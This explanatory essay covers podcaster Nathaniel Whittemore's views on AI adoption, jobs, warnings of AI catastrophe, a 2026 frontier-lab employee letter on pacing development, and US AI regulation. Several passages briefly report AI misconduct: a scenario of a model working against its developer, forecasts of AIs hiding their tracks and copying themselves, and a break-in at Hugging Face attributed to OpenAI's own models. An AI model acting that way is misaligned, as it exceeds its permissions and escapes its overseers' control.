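# Nathaniel Whittemore and The AI Daily Brief on AI Policy and Safety

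## Who is Nathaniel Whittemore, and why does he urge faster adoption of AI?

Nathaniel Whittemore, who goes by his initials NLW on air, hosts The AI Daily Brief, a podcast and video show that covers AI news six days a week. It began in April 2023 as The AI Breakdown. He also runs Superintelligent, a company that advises businesses on using AI. He thinks most organisations are adopting AI too slowly, and he brings that view to the show's regular commentary on AI risk, regulation and the conduct of the companies that build AI.

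Whittemore covered cryptocurrency before he started covering AI. According to AI Engineer's *Nathaniel Whittemore (NLW)*, a conference speaker profile, he studied history at Northwestern University, graduated in 2006 and co-founded the university's Center for Global Engagement. He became founding editor of the social-entrepreneurship publication at Change.org, the petition site, and then a principal at Learn Capital, which invests in education companies. After that he hosted The Breakdown, a daily podcast on cryptocurrency and macroeconomics. The crypto news outlet CoinDesk distributed it, and Blockworks, another crypto media company, later bought it. In mid-2024 he was still making both The Breakdown and The AI Daily Brief every day.

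He drew one link between the two fields himself that year, in Modern CTO's *Uncovering the Ethical Dilemmas of AI with Nathaniel Whittemore, Founder at Superintelligent*. He said crypto attracts principled people but can warp them into "crazy internet warriors". He admired Erik Voorhees, a crypto entrepreneur who had moved into AI with Venice, a lightly restricted chatbot service. Whittemore thought such a service could win users from the big companies only by being open and answering questions they refuse. He was talking about products, not how governments should regulate either industry.

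### The show and the company

Episodes open with about five minutes of headlines, followed by advertisements and one main story. Whittemore does few interviews. In The AI Daily Brief's *Who Will Adapt Best to AI Disruption?* (2026), the headlines ranged from OpenAI's promise to pay its own way on electricity to remarks at Davos by the heads of Microsoft, JPMorgan and Nvidia. The main story was an economics paper. Whittemore spent most of the segment relaying its findings and gave his own opinion only in the last few minutes. He also fills much of the headlines with other people's posts. In The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn't Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026), he reads out three strangers' reactions to a single rumoured acquisition, and a listener can easily mistake such quoted opinions for his own.

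Every's *How a Top Podcaster Rides the AI Wave* (July 2024) described the show as top-ranked on the technology charts, with more than 300 episodes. In January 2026, Whittemore said that over 5,000 people were taking part in his New Year's AI skills programme. This suggests the show has a core of committed listeners, though it doesn't measure the total audience.

The show covers everything from creative tools to "alignment and x-risk", according to its standing description on the page for Whittemore's *All the Cool Things People are Vibe Coding* (2025). Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Much of the news concerns the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An open-weight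 model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

Superintelligent started in October 2023 as an education business. Whittemore recalled in McKinsey's *The Committed Innovator* that the company sold video tutorials because it believed employees did not know how to use the new tools. But people who knew how to use the tools often didn't know what to use them for, and by the autumn of 2024 the platform also let teams show one another what they were doing. Superintelligent then introduced an "agent readiness audit" to help firms adopt AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of several steps on their own. The company uses voice agents to interview people across a client's workforce, which lets it question everyone rather than a sample. It then analyses the answers and recommends where the firm should deploy agents first.

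A newer version, which he calls "plateau breaker", is for firms that have stopped making progress a year or two into an AI strategy. Some have data in poor shape. In others, one department is far ahead of the rest, or nobody has written down how a process works.

Superintelligent also advertises on the podcast, where Whittemore introduces it as "my company". Most of the outside sponsors are in related businesses. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, and Robots & Pencils, which builds AI systems for businesses, both sponsored the January and July episodes above. Whittemore also makes a separate podcast with KPMG. Other sponsors in 2026 included the coding-tool makers Zencoder and Blitzy, the software company Airtable, and AIUC, which promotes a standard for AI agents. The AIUC advertisement sounds much like the rest of the show, with Whittemore telling regular listeners in the first person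 that he has been following the standard and explaining what piqued his interest.

### The case for moving fast

In the episode *Why Your Company Needs to Move Faster on AI*, Whittemore argues that change is coming faster than people think, that AI will transform more than they think, and that the next year or two will determine the winners. The urgency depends on the last claim, because if a company could catch up in 2029 by buying whatever works by then, rapid change would be a reason to watch closely and wait.

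He thinks it could not because the disadvantage compounds. "Linear growth in an exponential environment is ultimately a compounding disadvantage", he says in an AI Daily Brief episode on the "AI acceleration gap", and he fears that a generation of knowledge workers will never fully catch up. The idea seems to be that someone who learns to direct AI agents this year will use them to master next year's tools, while a colleague still waiting for permission to use a chatbot will start further behind each time.

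Whittemore has surveyed his own audience for evidence that adopting AI benefits organisations. The AI Daily Brief's first readout of the results drew on more than 1,200 respondents and 5,000 uses of AI. It reported that 82% of organisations had a positive return and 37% had a significant or transformational impact. The respondents volunteered, and people who follow a daily AI show are not typical of business. Whittemore himself treats the findings as directional, as AI Engineer notes. Even at face value, the findings bear only on whether AI is worth having, and don't show whether a firm that starts in 2026 will do better than one that starts in 2028.

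Some of what Whittemore told McKinsey gives firms a reason to wait. Many firms get stuck on process mapping, the slow work of charting how a company does its work so that agents can take it over. Offering this service would be a natural extension of Superintelligent's work, and Whittemore expects firms to spend billions of dollars on it. He does not want to sell it, because he thinks agents will find their own ways of working and make the charts obsolete. A firm that waits could therefore avoid paying for the mapping. He also observed that with most new technologies a tiny fraction of people find the good uses and everyone else copies them, which helps explain why firms that adopt later can spend less.

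He has a better argument in the plateaus. Sorting out data and getting departments to agree take a long time whatever tools a firm uses, so a firm that starts late will probably finish late. That is a reason to start the dull work now, but it doesn't show that the race ends in two years.

### Jobs

The faster companies adopt AI, the sooner it matters what happens to the people whose tasks it takes over. The best-known warning comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reported that an essay of January 2026 repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs with the same one-to-five-year window, which made the deadline eight months later. By May, Lichtenberg's *Dario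 Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026) was describing Amodei as "changing the narrative".

Whittemore answers this kind of warning most fully in The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Actually Won't Take Your Job* (March 2026). It does not mention Amodei, and it disputes the claim that AI will replace *all* jobs, which is much broader than Amodei's claim and easier to refute.

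Some of his points do bear on the narrower forecast. He thinks companies blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, and cites a Resume.org survey of a thousand hiring managers. Nearly 60% said they play up AI's role in layoffs because that is received better than admitting to financial trouble, and only 9% said AI had fully replaced any roles. He also doubts that the upheaval in software engineering will be repeated everywhere else, because code can be checked, whereas most office work has no clear test of right and wrong. Finally, people often want to deal with another person. On a 55-hour journey home from South America, Whittemore found AI useful until something went badly wrong, and then he wanted a human he could persuade to bend the rules.

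Whittemore relies most on the argument that human wants are "basically unlimited", so when technology makes something cheaper, people ask for more of it and for things nobody could offer before. He cites his own work, saying that more than 90% of his uses of AI are for things he never used to do. He expects that companies using AI to do more with their existing staff will outcompete those using it to do the same work with fewer people. On Twitter, he said that companies which give every employee a team of agents will "kick the crap out of" those that replace their teams with agents. He adds that earlier scares, from textile machinery to cash machines, all ended in expansion.

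This is a respectable economic argument, but it shows only that there will be more output. Whether the extra output needs people depends on what machines still cannot do, and the history of cash machines is a weak guide to that. Whittemore had made the point himself two months before. The paper in The AI Daily Brief's January episode scored occupations on "adaptive capacity", meaning how well workers could cope with losing a job, based on their savings, age, local labour market density and how far their skills transfer. It found that about 26.5 million American workers, including software developers and lawyers, are highly exposed to AI but well placed to adapt. Another 6.1 million are exposed and poorly placed to adapt. They are mostly in clerical and administrative work, often in college towns and state capitals, and 86% of them are women.

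Whittemore objected that every component of the score assumes there are other jobs to move to. The historical studies behind it describe plant closures and trade shocks, which were local events in an otherwise stable economy. AI might affect secretaries, claims processors, customer service representatives and office clerks all at once, so that none of those occupations can absorb people from the others. He asked what happens "if there's simply less demand for human cognitive labor in aggregate", and left the question open. This is also a strong objection to his own March episode. In January he concluded that the 6.1 million will be hit first whatever happens in the long run, and that help should reach them quickly "while we figure out the rest".

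In the March episode, Whittemore also concedes that the transition could be "extremely painful", and that past technologies wiped out whole categories of work even as total employment grew. In the short and medium term, he worries more about pressure on wages than about outright replacement. He draws on Clara Shih, who formerly ran AI at Salesforce, to explain that displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and push down pay. He calls the country close to "bereft of ideas" on retraining, and has little faith that the White House's proposals will supply any. This casts doubt on another of his arguments, that if AI did take most jobs, society would have to reorganise itself so as not to punish people for lacking one. Perhaps it would, but a country that doesn't know how to retrain a few million clerks is poorly prepared to do so.

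The 2026 figures so far support Whittemore's view. In July he devoted a main segment to an essay by Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's own company. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary of the episode, McCrory found that AI had not materially raised American unemployment, then 4.2%, and that workers in the most exposed roles showed no unexpected joblessness. McCrory also did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. The rate was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, and the true number is lower if Whittemore is right that companies use AI as an excuse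 for layoffs.

Amodei's forecast still has years to run, though, and it was about entry-level work, which the unemployment rate tracks poorly. Layoff counts miss junior jobs that firms never advertise, and the July episode also noted signs that AI's effect was appearing first in weaker hiring of young workers. In the November report, unemployment was 4.0%, but hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000. These signs are roughly what one would expect in the early stages of Amodei's scenario, but also in an ordinary slowdown, so they don't prove that AI is the cause.

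### The conflict of interest

*Is AI Doom Going Out of Style?* (2026), from The AI Daily Brief's newsletter, gives two reasons to discount AI builders' predictions about jobs. They have incentives, with stock market listings on the way, and they have blind spots, because they are not economists. Both reasons also apply to Whittemore. He is not an economist, and he told McKinsey that "the podcast is the funnel for Superintelligent". A listener convinced that their company must move faster on AI is a likely customer for an audit and for KPMG.

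The AI Daily Brief's *Why an AGI Delay Doesn't Mean an AI Bubble* (2025) offers him a partial defence, because it implies that a business like his does not depend on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of work) arriving soon. The episode responds to an interview in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that AGI was further off than the industry tended to say. It distinguishes "builder AI", the making of more capable models, from "applied AI", the much longer work of getting value out of them inside companies with long-entrenched processes. If the models stopped improving tomorrow, companies would still have years of applied work ahead of them, and Superintelligent sells help with that work.

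This defence against the charge of hyping AGI holds up, because he has no obvious commercial need for superhuman machines by 2028. But it doesn't defend his advice to hurry, since Superintelligent gains from clients' sense of urgency whether the models are improving quickly or not at all. Still, the conflict of interest doesn't discredit everything he says about work. Staying out of process mapping means forgoing revenue, and his objection to the January paper made the outlook for office workers bleaker than the paper did. His claim that the next year or two will settle who wins deserves caution, because it has the least evidence behind it and helps sales the most.

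## What does he object to in warnings of AI catastrophe?

Whittemore thinks that people who warn of AI catastrophe leave out how everyone else would react as the danger grew. In The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, on 29 July 2026, he said that people discussing existential risk had always pictured the world waking up one morning with control already gone. He objected that this picture denies people "the agency and the merits of our own brains", and he never thought it realistic that humanity would "sleepwalk into disaster".

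The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will cause smaller alarms before it causes a catastrophe.
2. Each alarm makes more people take notice and join the argument over what to do.
3. People who have taken notice can work out a response before things get too bad.
4. So the worst outcomes are less likely than the warnings suggest.

He states the first two premises outright, and 2026 provided good examples. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the news pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. Whittemore points to the many AI bills and policy proposals now in circulation, but says that whether they are any good is "a totally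 different question". The third premise depends on that question, because a government can pay close attention and still pass useless laws.

Whittemore has long had this complaint. He had been making episodes about AI safety since 2023, and in July he spoke of having had trouble with the x-risk discourse "in the past". By 2026 he could name the moments that would wake people up instead of having to predict them, and he counted a petition from inside the AI companies as one of the best.

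### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Employees of the frontier labs published the petition, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI's abilities might grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Society might need more time, they argued, but each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

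The signatories wanted the ability to pace frontier development, meaning to slow it by agreement among companies or governments, if the need arose. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Whittemore explained the reasoning with the example of a boat trip. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of an afternoon storm, you don't ignore the forecast just because the storm isn't certain.

The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when it appeared and 1,224 by the time he recorded. The signers included Anthropic's Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, a newer lab. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI commentator thezvi reproduced a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.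 A much larger share of the best-known researchers signed, so the letter is good evidence of alarm among leading researchers but weaker evidence about the other 96% of staff.

Much of the episode consists of other people's objections. The investor Steven Sinofsky told the signatories to quit if they disliked what their employers were doing. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, thought that global limits would help the two leading labs and hurt everyone else. Whittemore's own main complaint was that the leaders' response "just reads as not serious". If the matter was so grave, he asked, why had Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, not put aside their differences and written a joint statement with their first thoughts on when pacing would become necessary? He thought they could also have set a date for the next round of talks and recruited the few other people who run frontier labs.

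He said he believed the vast majority of the employees were using the means available to them to make their voices heard, rather than showing off. The summary at the top of the next day's AI Daily Brief newsletter is harsher, listing virtue signalling among several criticisms that all have "merit". He objected to open letters as a method. Their force comes from showing who signed, and he thinks the public is already sick of the gap between how people present themselves online and how they behave.

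The leaders had done more than the letter showed. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials. He also said he wanted to avoid anything that felt like collusion among the labs. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, mentioned antitrust problems, since competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. These concerns are real obstacles to a private deal, but much less of an obstacle to a public statement of the conditions under which two chief executives would want a slowdown.

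thezvi defends the letter on different grounds, arguing that it said about as much as it could while still attracting so many important names. That seems right for a petition, because each extra detail would have cost signatures. It doesn't excuse Altman and Amodei, who needed only each other's signature for the statement Whittemore had in mind. His criticism holds up against the two of them better than it does against the staff.

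### What the public hears

Whittemore also thought the letter would make outsiders angrier at the industry because of the phrase "competitive pressure", which he understood as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each think a slower pace would be safer. If one slows down, the other can take the lead by keeping going. If one keeps going, the other would fall behind by slowing down, and the danger would remain. Both therefore keep going, even though both would be better off if both slowed down.

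He predicted that most people will instead hear that the companies don't want to stop making money while their competitors still are. He said chief executives get the same response whenever they go on television to list the dangers of AI and then explain that somebody else, or China, would build it anyway. To most people, the only acceptable reason for building something so risky is that the benefits far outweigh the risks.

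He offers no polling for this, but it is a plausible reading of how the phrase sounds. It doesn't resolve the dilemma, though, because a lab could explain the benefits of AI well and still be unable to slow down without giving a rival the lead. More usefully, Whittemore suggested that the letter should have been frank about China. He argued that the signatories know pacing cannot work without China, and that dealing with Beijing is the one job the labs cannot do themselves. He took this to be the unstated reason for appealing to Washington, though he has a low opinion of the people making AI policy there.

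He still called the letter good news. He said the existence of such letters would "significantly decrease the chance that the worst scenarios come to pass". He thought even the acrimony showed that people were taking part in the story, which should create "immense, immense optimism".

### Racing with open eyes

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can fully understand the danger and still make the choice that produces it, because of what each expects the other to do. The letter that Whittemore treats as evidence against sleepwalking describes this sort of trap. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wrote of a "deadly race" in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His colleague Jason Wolfe observed that competition rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*,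 reported the same view from outside experts, who said that no single company could credibly slow down on its own.

Many risk arguments already assume that people will notice the danger. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a company that finds evidence that its most advanced model is working against the company. The news leaks and the public is furious. In one of the two endings, the people in charge carry on anyway because a Chinese rival is close behind. Whittemore's objection doesn't address scenarios like this, in which people notice the danger but their response fails.

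Whittemore's objection has more force against the older picture of a machine that seems harmless until the day it takes over. Some people still fear something close to that. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic people in the field, thought the letter too soft. He described future AIs that learn to hide their tracks, copy themselves and increase their own intelligence. Whittemore can fairly reply that systems rarely become good at hiding all at once, and that clumsy early attempts would give them away. The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, partly supports him. Hugging Face caught the intruder itself, but OpenAI realised only days later that its own models were responsible.

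The third premise also requires the alarm to come early enough for people to agree on a response and carry it out. Some of the experts Nolan describes want a deal like those in nuclear arms control, with each side able to verify that the other is complying. The first talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on limiting strategic weapons began in November 1969 and took two and a half years to produce a treaty, in May 1972. In his reasons for signing, Wolfe wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, plausible within two years. If he is right about the timing, it could still be too late even if the world had taken the danger seriously in the summer of 2026. Beijing was also in no mood to start talks. In the week of the letter, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism".

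It also seems odd to criticise warnings for ignoring the way people wake up to danger, since warnings are one of the things that wake them. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a one-sentence statement, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, that called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories were trying to make sure people noticed the danger, and nothing in their statement implies that people will fail to.

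Whittemore would probably answer that events, rather than warnings, woke people up in 2026. He names Mythos, and he treats the Hugging Face break-in as a major catalyst for the letter. That is true but incomplete, because Anthropic explained its support for the letter by citing its own research, published in June, on AI systems that improve themselves. That research was a warning about where the technology was heading, and it came out before the break-in. The letter is also a warning. He can't easily count it as a reason for optimism while treating the warnings that led up to it as a failure to understand people.

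Some of the people Whittemore disagrees with share his view of the direction of the effect, though. thezvi, who fears that AI could kill everyone, wrote that the letter noticeably raised his hope of survival, partly because it showed that such a letter could attract this much support. Kokotajlo revised his published probabilities and became substantially more optimistic that humanity would choose wisely, but neither he nor thezvi concluded that the danger had passed.

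### The comparison with a market bubble

Whittemore supports his argument by comparing the letter to warnings of a financial bubble. The week before the letter, in The AI Daily Brief's *A Field Guide to AI Market Freakouts* (2026), he reviewed the scares that have hit AI shares since ChatGPT appeared. Investors had worried about cheap Chinese models, about chipmakers funding their own customers, and about companies capping what their staff spend on AI. He grumbled that a generation had watched *The Big Short*, a film about the 2008 crash, and then spent a decade calling everything a bubble. Yet he concluded that this habit is "one of the biggest things preventing a runaway bubble". In the July episode on the letter, he said that he "begrudgingly" saw it in much the same way.

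In markets, the idea has a mechanism. Investors who think AI shares are overpriced can sell them, and lenders who doubt a data centre will be profitable can refuse the loan, so each scare shrinks any bubble a little. One of the episode's examples is Google, whose shares fell when it announced $200 billion of capital spending, even though its cloud business had grown by 82%.

There is less historical support for the claim that loud doubts prevent a catastrophic bubble. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, warned of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996. The Nasdaq share index kept climbing for more than three years, then lost over three-quarters of its value. Sceptics who sell too early lose money, and after a few years many of them stop selling or lose their clients. In the same episode, Whittemore mocks two prominent AI sceptics, Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron, saying that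 following their arguments would have cost investors money. If doubters lose money this way, they can do little to restrain a bubble. After years of public doubts, The AI Daily Brief still ran an episode on 23 October about signs of a bubble, including chips sitting in warehouses and shaky data-centre debt.

The parallel is weaker still for the risk of losing control of AI. A worried researcher has nothing to sell that would slow the lab down, and the lab can replace a researcher who resigns. Investors' doubts do not help much either, because they are mostly about whether the spending will pay off, and a lab under pressure to justify its spending has more reason to hurry. Axios says shares tied to AI make up roughly 40% of the stock market and lists the money at stake among the main obstacles to a slowdown.

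### After Coxon's resignation

Six weeks after the letter, Jacob Coxon took the advice Sinofsky had given the signatories and resigned from Anthropic, on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years doing research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He wanted a coordinated slowdown and wrote, in a passage quoted by The Rundown AI, that preventing a global race might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

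Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That matters for Whittemore's point about public opinion, because someone who gave up the shares is hard to dismiss as wanting to keep making money while complaining about the risks.

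The weeks that followed, which Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, fit the first two premises of the sleepwalking argument very well. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon by putting the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Amodei published an essay calling for labs and countries to cooperate on pacing and to let in more outside observers. This was some of what Whittemore had asked for in July, though Amodei published it without Altman.

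Hubinger's figure fits poorly with the rest of the argument. He gave it in September, after Mythos, Hugging Face and the letter signed by more than a thousand of his peers. By then he had seen the world become more aware of the danger, and he still put the risk above one in ten. Coxon complained that the labs keep racing even though their own staff understand the danger, so more understanding would not obviously stop the race.

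Whittemore's best reply is that he said attention *decreases the chance* of the worst outcomes, not that it guarantees safety. A risk can fall a long way and still be above 10%. This argument is easy to accept, but it removes most of his disagreement with Hubinger, because people who estimate the probability of catastrophe have usually allowed to some extent for efforts to prevent it. To show that Hubinger is too gloomy, Whittemore would have to explain how much difference attention makes, and in July he gave no figure of his own.

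According to its notes in The AI Daily Brief's episode list, "The Rise of the AI Moderates" (27 September) discusses a growing number of people who reject the choice between unchecked optimism and inevitable doom, and explores the arguments of the political theorist Francis Fukuyama and others. Franzen had taken a similar position six days earlier, writing that he feared what people would do to one another with AI more than he feared extinction. The notes to an episode from that summer, "The Right Way to Worry About AI", credit Whittemore with a similar view, that AI-made viruses and secretly coordinating agents call for serious preparation, without panic or rushed regulation.

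"The Real Risks of AI Agents" followed on 28 September. Its notes start from the idea that agents can cause serious disruption without threatening human existence, and the episode covered security incidents at OpenAI and the limits of the permissions people give agents. Trusting people to learn along the way is most reasonable for harms like these. A company whose agent deletes the wrong files can restrict what agents may touch, and other companies can copy the fix before the same thing happens to them. Soares and Coxon worry about a failure that would leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

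## What does he think governments should do about AI?

Whittemore doesn't trust governments with power over AI, but he thinks a slowdown may require giving it to them. In The AI Daily Brief's episode on the Pacing the Frontier letter, on 29 July 2026, he said, "Once power is handed to the government, it does not come back". He then allowed that people may have to take that risk, because only governments are in a position to coordinate internationally.

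Part of this is a complaint about the people in office. American AI policy, he said, comes from a chief of staff, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, someone "loud on Twitter" who worked in government for about five minutes, and the president's mood. He thought many people who build AI were picturing *The West Wing*, a television drama about a conscientious president and his clever staff, and he called that naive. He had just read out a comment by Prinz, a lawyer who writes about AI online, warning that the signatories wanted rule by "a wise technocrat" and would get "a ragtag bunch of political animals" instead.

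The claim that power never comes back is much broader, since it would apply to a competent White House too. Whittemore gave no examples, and recent AI policy includes several counterexamples. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In 2025 Trump's administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules. By December it was allowing sales of the far more powerful H200.

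But Washington has also taken back powers it had given up. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how a new frontier model led officials to reconsider a year later. By June 2026 the White House was asking to see the most capable models before release. Whittemore's remark about the president's moods is the better objection, because a company can plan around a permanent rule more easily than around one that disappears and returns within eighteen months.

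His concession about China also commits him to more than he acknowledged. Washington cannot promise Beijing that American labs will slow down unless it can make them slow down, and Beijing would want proof. A deal would therefore need inspectors and penalties at home, the kind of power he doesn't want to hand over. He did not say who should hold that power or what limits would make it tolerable. Congress could, for instance, make it expire unless legislators voted to renew it.

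### State laws and the White House framework

Trump has also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he issued an order that used federal funding and enforcement against state AI laws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*. Writing as NLW, Whittemore previewed the order earlier that month in *The AI Daily Brief Newsletter is Back*. He called it "majorly contentious" and thought the politics might matter even more than the policy. He also said political stories have to be "pretty punchy" to become the main segment, because most of his listeners are practical and business-minded. This may be why he has said more about who is winning the fights over regulation than about what the rules should contain.

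He gave more of his own opinions in The AI Daily Brief's *The Coming AI Rules Battle* (2026). The White House had just published four pages of recommendations to Congress on child safety, electricity bills near data centres, copyright, free speech, innovation and worker training. The longest part was about preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

Whittemore did not say whether he favours preemption. He read out an objection from Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, that preemption only makes sense if the federal law is thorough enough to replace the state laws. The framework fell far short of that and, as the reporter Eric Geller pointed out, did not even mention cybersecurity. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn went to the other extreme with a 291-page bill, which Whittemore called a "behemoth". He used a hostile critic, Adam Thierer, to sum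 up the reaction to the bill. Thierer predicted ruinous compliance costs for small companies.

The framework also asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator. Whittemore found this one of its more interesting proposals and explained the reasoning sympathetically. If AI is going to affect everything, a "mega-agency" would have to deal with every other regulator, so it may be simpler to let the existing ones develop their own expertise. That works well for a lending model or a medical chatbot, where a regulator already knows the field, but less well for a general model that can break into computers in any industry. Within three months, the White House had ordered a separate testing process for models like that.

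His clearest demand was for "a mass-scale nationwide upskilling effort". He was glad that the framework included training, but thought the administration had "absolutely no idea" what it would mean in practice. Earlier in the episode he had praised FedEx for training all 400,000 of its workers in a programme that it tailors to each person and keeps updating, because he thinks ordinary courses and certificates can't keep up with AI. A national version would be a huge undertaking for a government that he thinks doesn't understand the subject. Still, it is consistent with his distrust of state power, since paying for training doesn't give officials a veto over anyone's product.

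He also warned against a New York bill that would let people sue over bad legal or medical advice from chatbots. He argued that companies would stop answering such questions for anyone who wasn't already a lawyer or doctor. He said many of the best stories about AI involve people understanding a diagnosis or a medical bill for the first time, so an "overly heavy-handed version" could be "extremely damaging". This is a real drawback that the bill's supporters need to consider. But his wording leaves room for a lighter version, which he did not describe. A rule that punished only reckless answers, for example, would keep most of the benefit he describes and still give an injured patient some recourse.

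### Testing models in secret

The June 2026 executive order created a voluntary system for reviewing and testing models with the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, according to *The White House's Executive Order on AI Model Testing Explained*, a podcast episode from the law firm Paul, Weiss. The final version asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model. An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90, according to *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, from the National Association of Manufacturers.

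On 4 August officials presented the detailed rules to a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They would not publish the rules or show them to other AI companies. Whittemore had expected to spend his whole main segment on the framework, but there was too little to discuss. In The AI Daily Brief's *Why the Data Center Fight Has Little to Do With AI* (2026), he complained that "maximum flexibility for the government comes with minimum knowability for the industry".

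He said outsiders still didn't know which models the rules covered, and the administration and the companies seemed not to have agreed on a definition. He also said that certain "trusted partners" would get early access to new models, but nobody would say who they were or whether foreign firms and allied governments could join them. This is a serious disadvantage for a small lab. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics feared the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start.

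Some secrecy may be justified, because a developer who knows the exact tests can train a model to pass them. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission whom Whittemore quoted at length, accepted that officials might need to classify the tests but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. He wanted Congress to write any necessary rules in public. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bill with a similar approach that would give the job to a civilian agency.

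Whittemore did not endorse either proposal, and his choice should depend on whether he objects more to secrecy or to permanence in government power. A law passed by Congress is public, while an executive order is easy to keep vague. But the order is easy to revoke, and the law is much harder to repeal. The expiry date mentioned above would partly address both objections.

The remaining option is for the labs to regulate themselves. Whittemore came closest to asking for that in July, when he wanted Altman and Amodei to agree on first steps without waiting for Washington. In October he included "Who should regulate it?" among the questions in The AI Daily Brief's *The 5 Debates Shaping AI* (2026) and spent about three of the 25 minutes on the choice between self-regulation and government oversight.

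### What he expects from the politics

His political forecasts are more definite than his views on AI rules. In December 2025 he noticed opponents of AI on the right becoming louder, and wondered whether they would break with Trump over the preemption order. By March he thought some of the White House's biggest difficulties were coming from its own right wing. He also thought Gottheimer's criticism left more room for a deal than it seemed to, because saying a framework "has a long way to go" is different from rejecting it.

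In the same March episode he discussed polling by David Shor of Blue Rose Research. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, but was rising faster than any other. Blue Rose also asked people to choose between funding new jobs and benefits, even at the expense of tech profits, and innovating to beat other countries. They overwhelmingly chose jobs and benefits. Whittemore pointed out that the question's wording was very likely to produce that answer, but he still took the result seriously because Trump voters preferred jobs and benefits by two to one.

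Whittemore singled out the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had sponsored AI regulation, as a flashpoint. Bores had become the top target of Leading the Future, a political spending group that opposes strict AI rules, and he lost his primary in June. The group's money may have helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was no friendlier to its aims. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety bill, and supported a moratorium on new data centres.

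Whittemore argued in August that the fight over data centres has much less to do with AI than it appears. He drew on reporting by Jasmine Sun, who found that people saw the buildings as imposed on them by a few billionaires without their consent. In November voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The votes can't show whether people objected to AI, electricity bills or billionaires. But if Whittemore and Sun are right, preemption could make the anger worse, because it moves decisions further from people who already feel they weren't consulted.

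The Democrats won the midterms on the same day. Whittemore released the episode "How the Midterm Results Change AI" on 4 November. Its notes in The AI Daily Brief's episode list include the question of how much will change despite the new scrutiny.

### Chips for China

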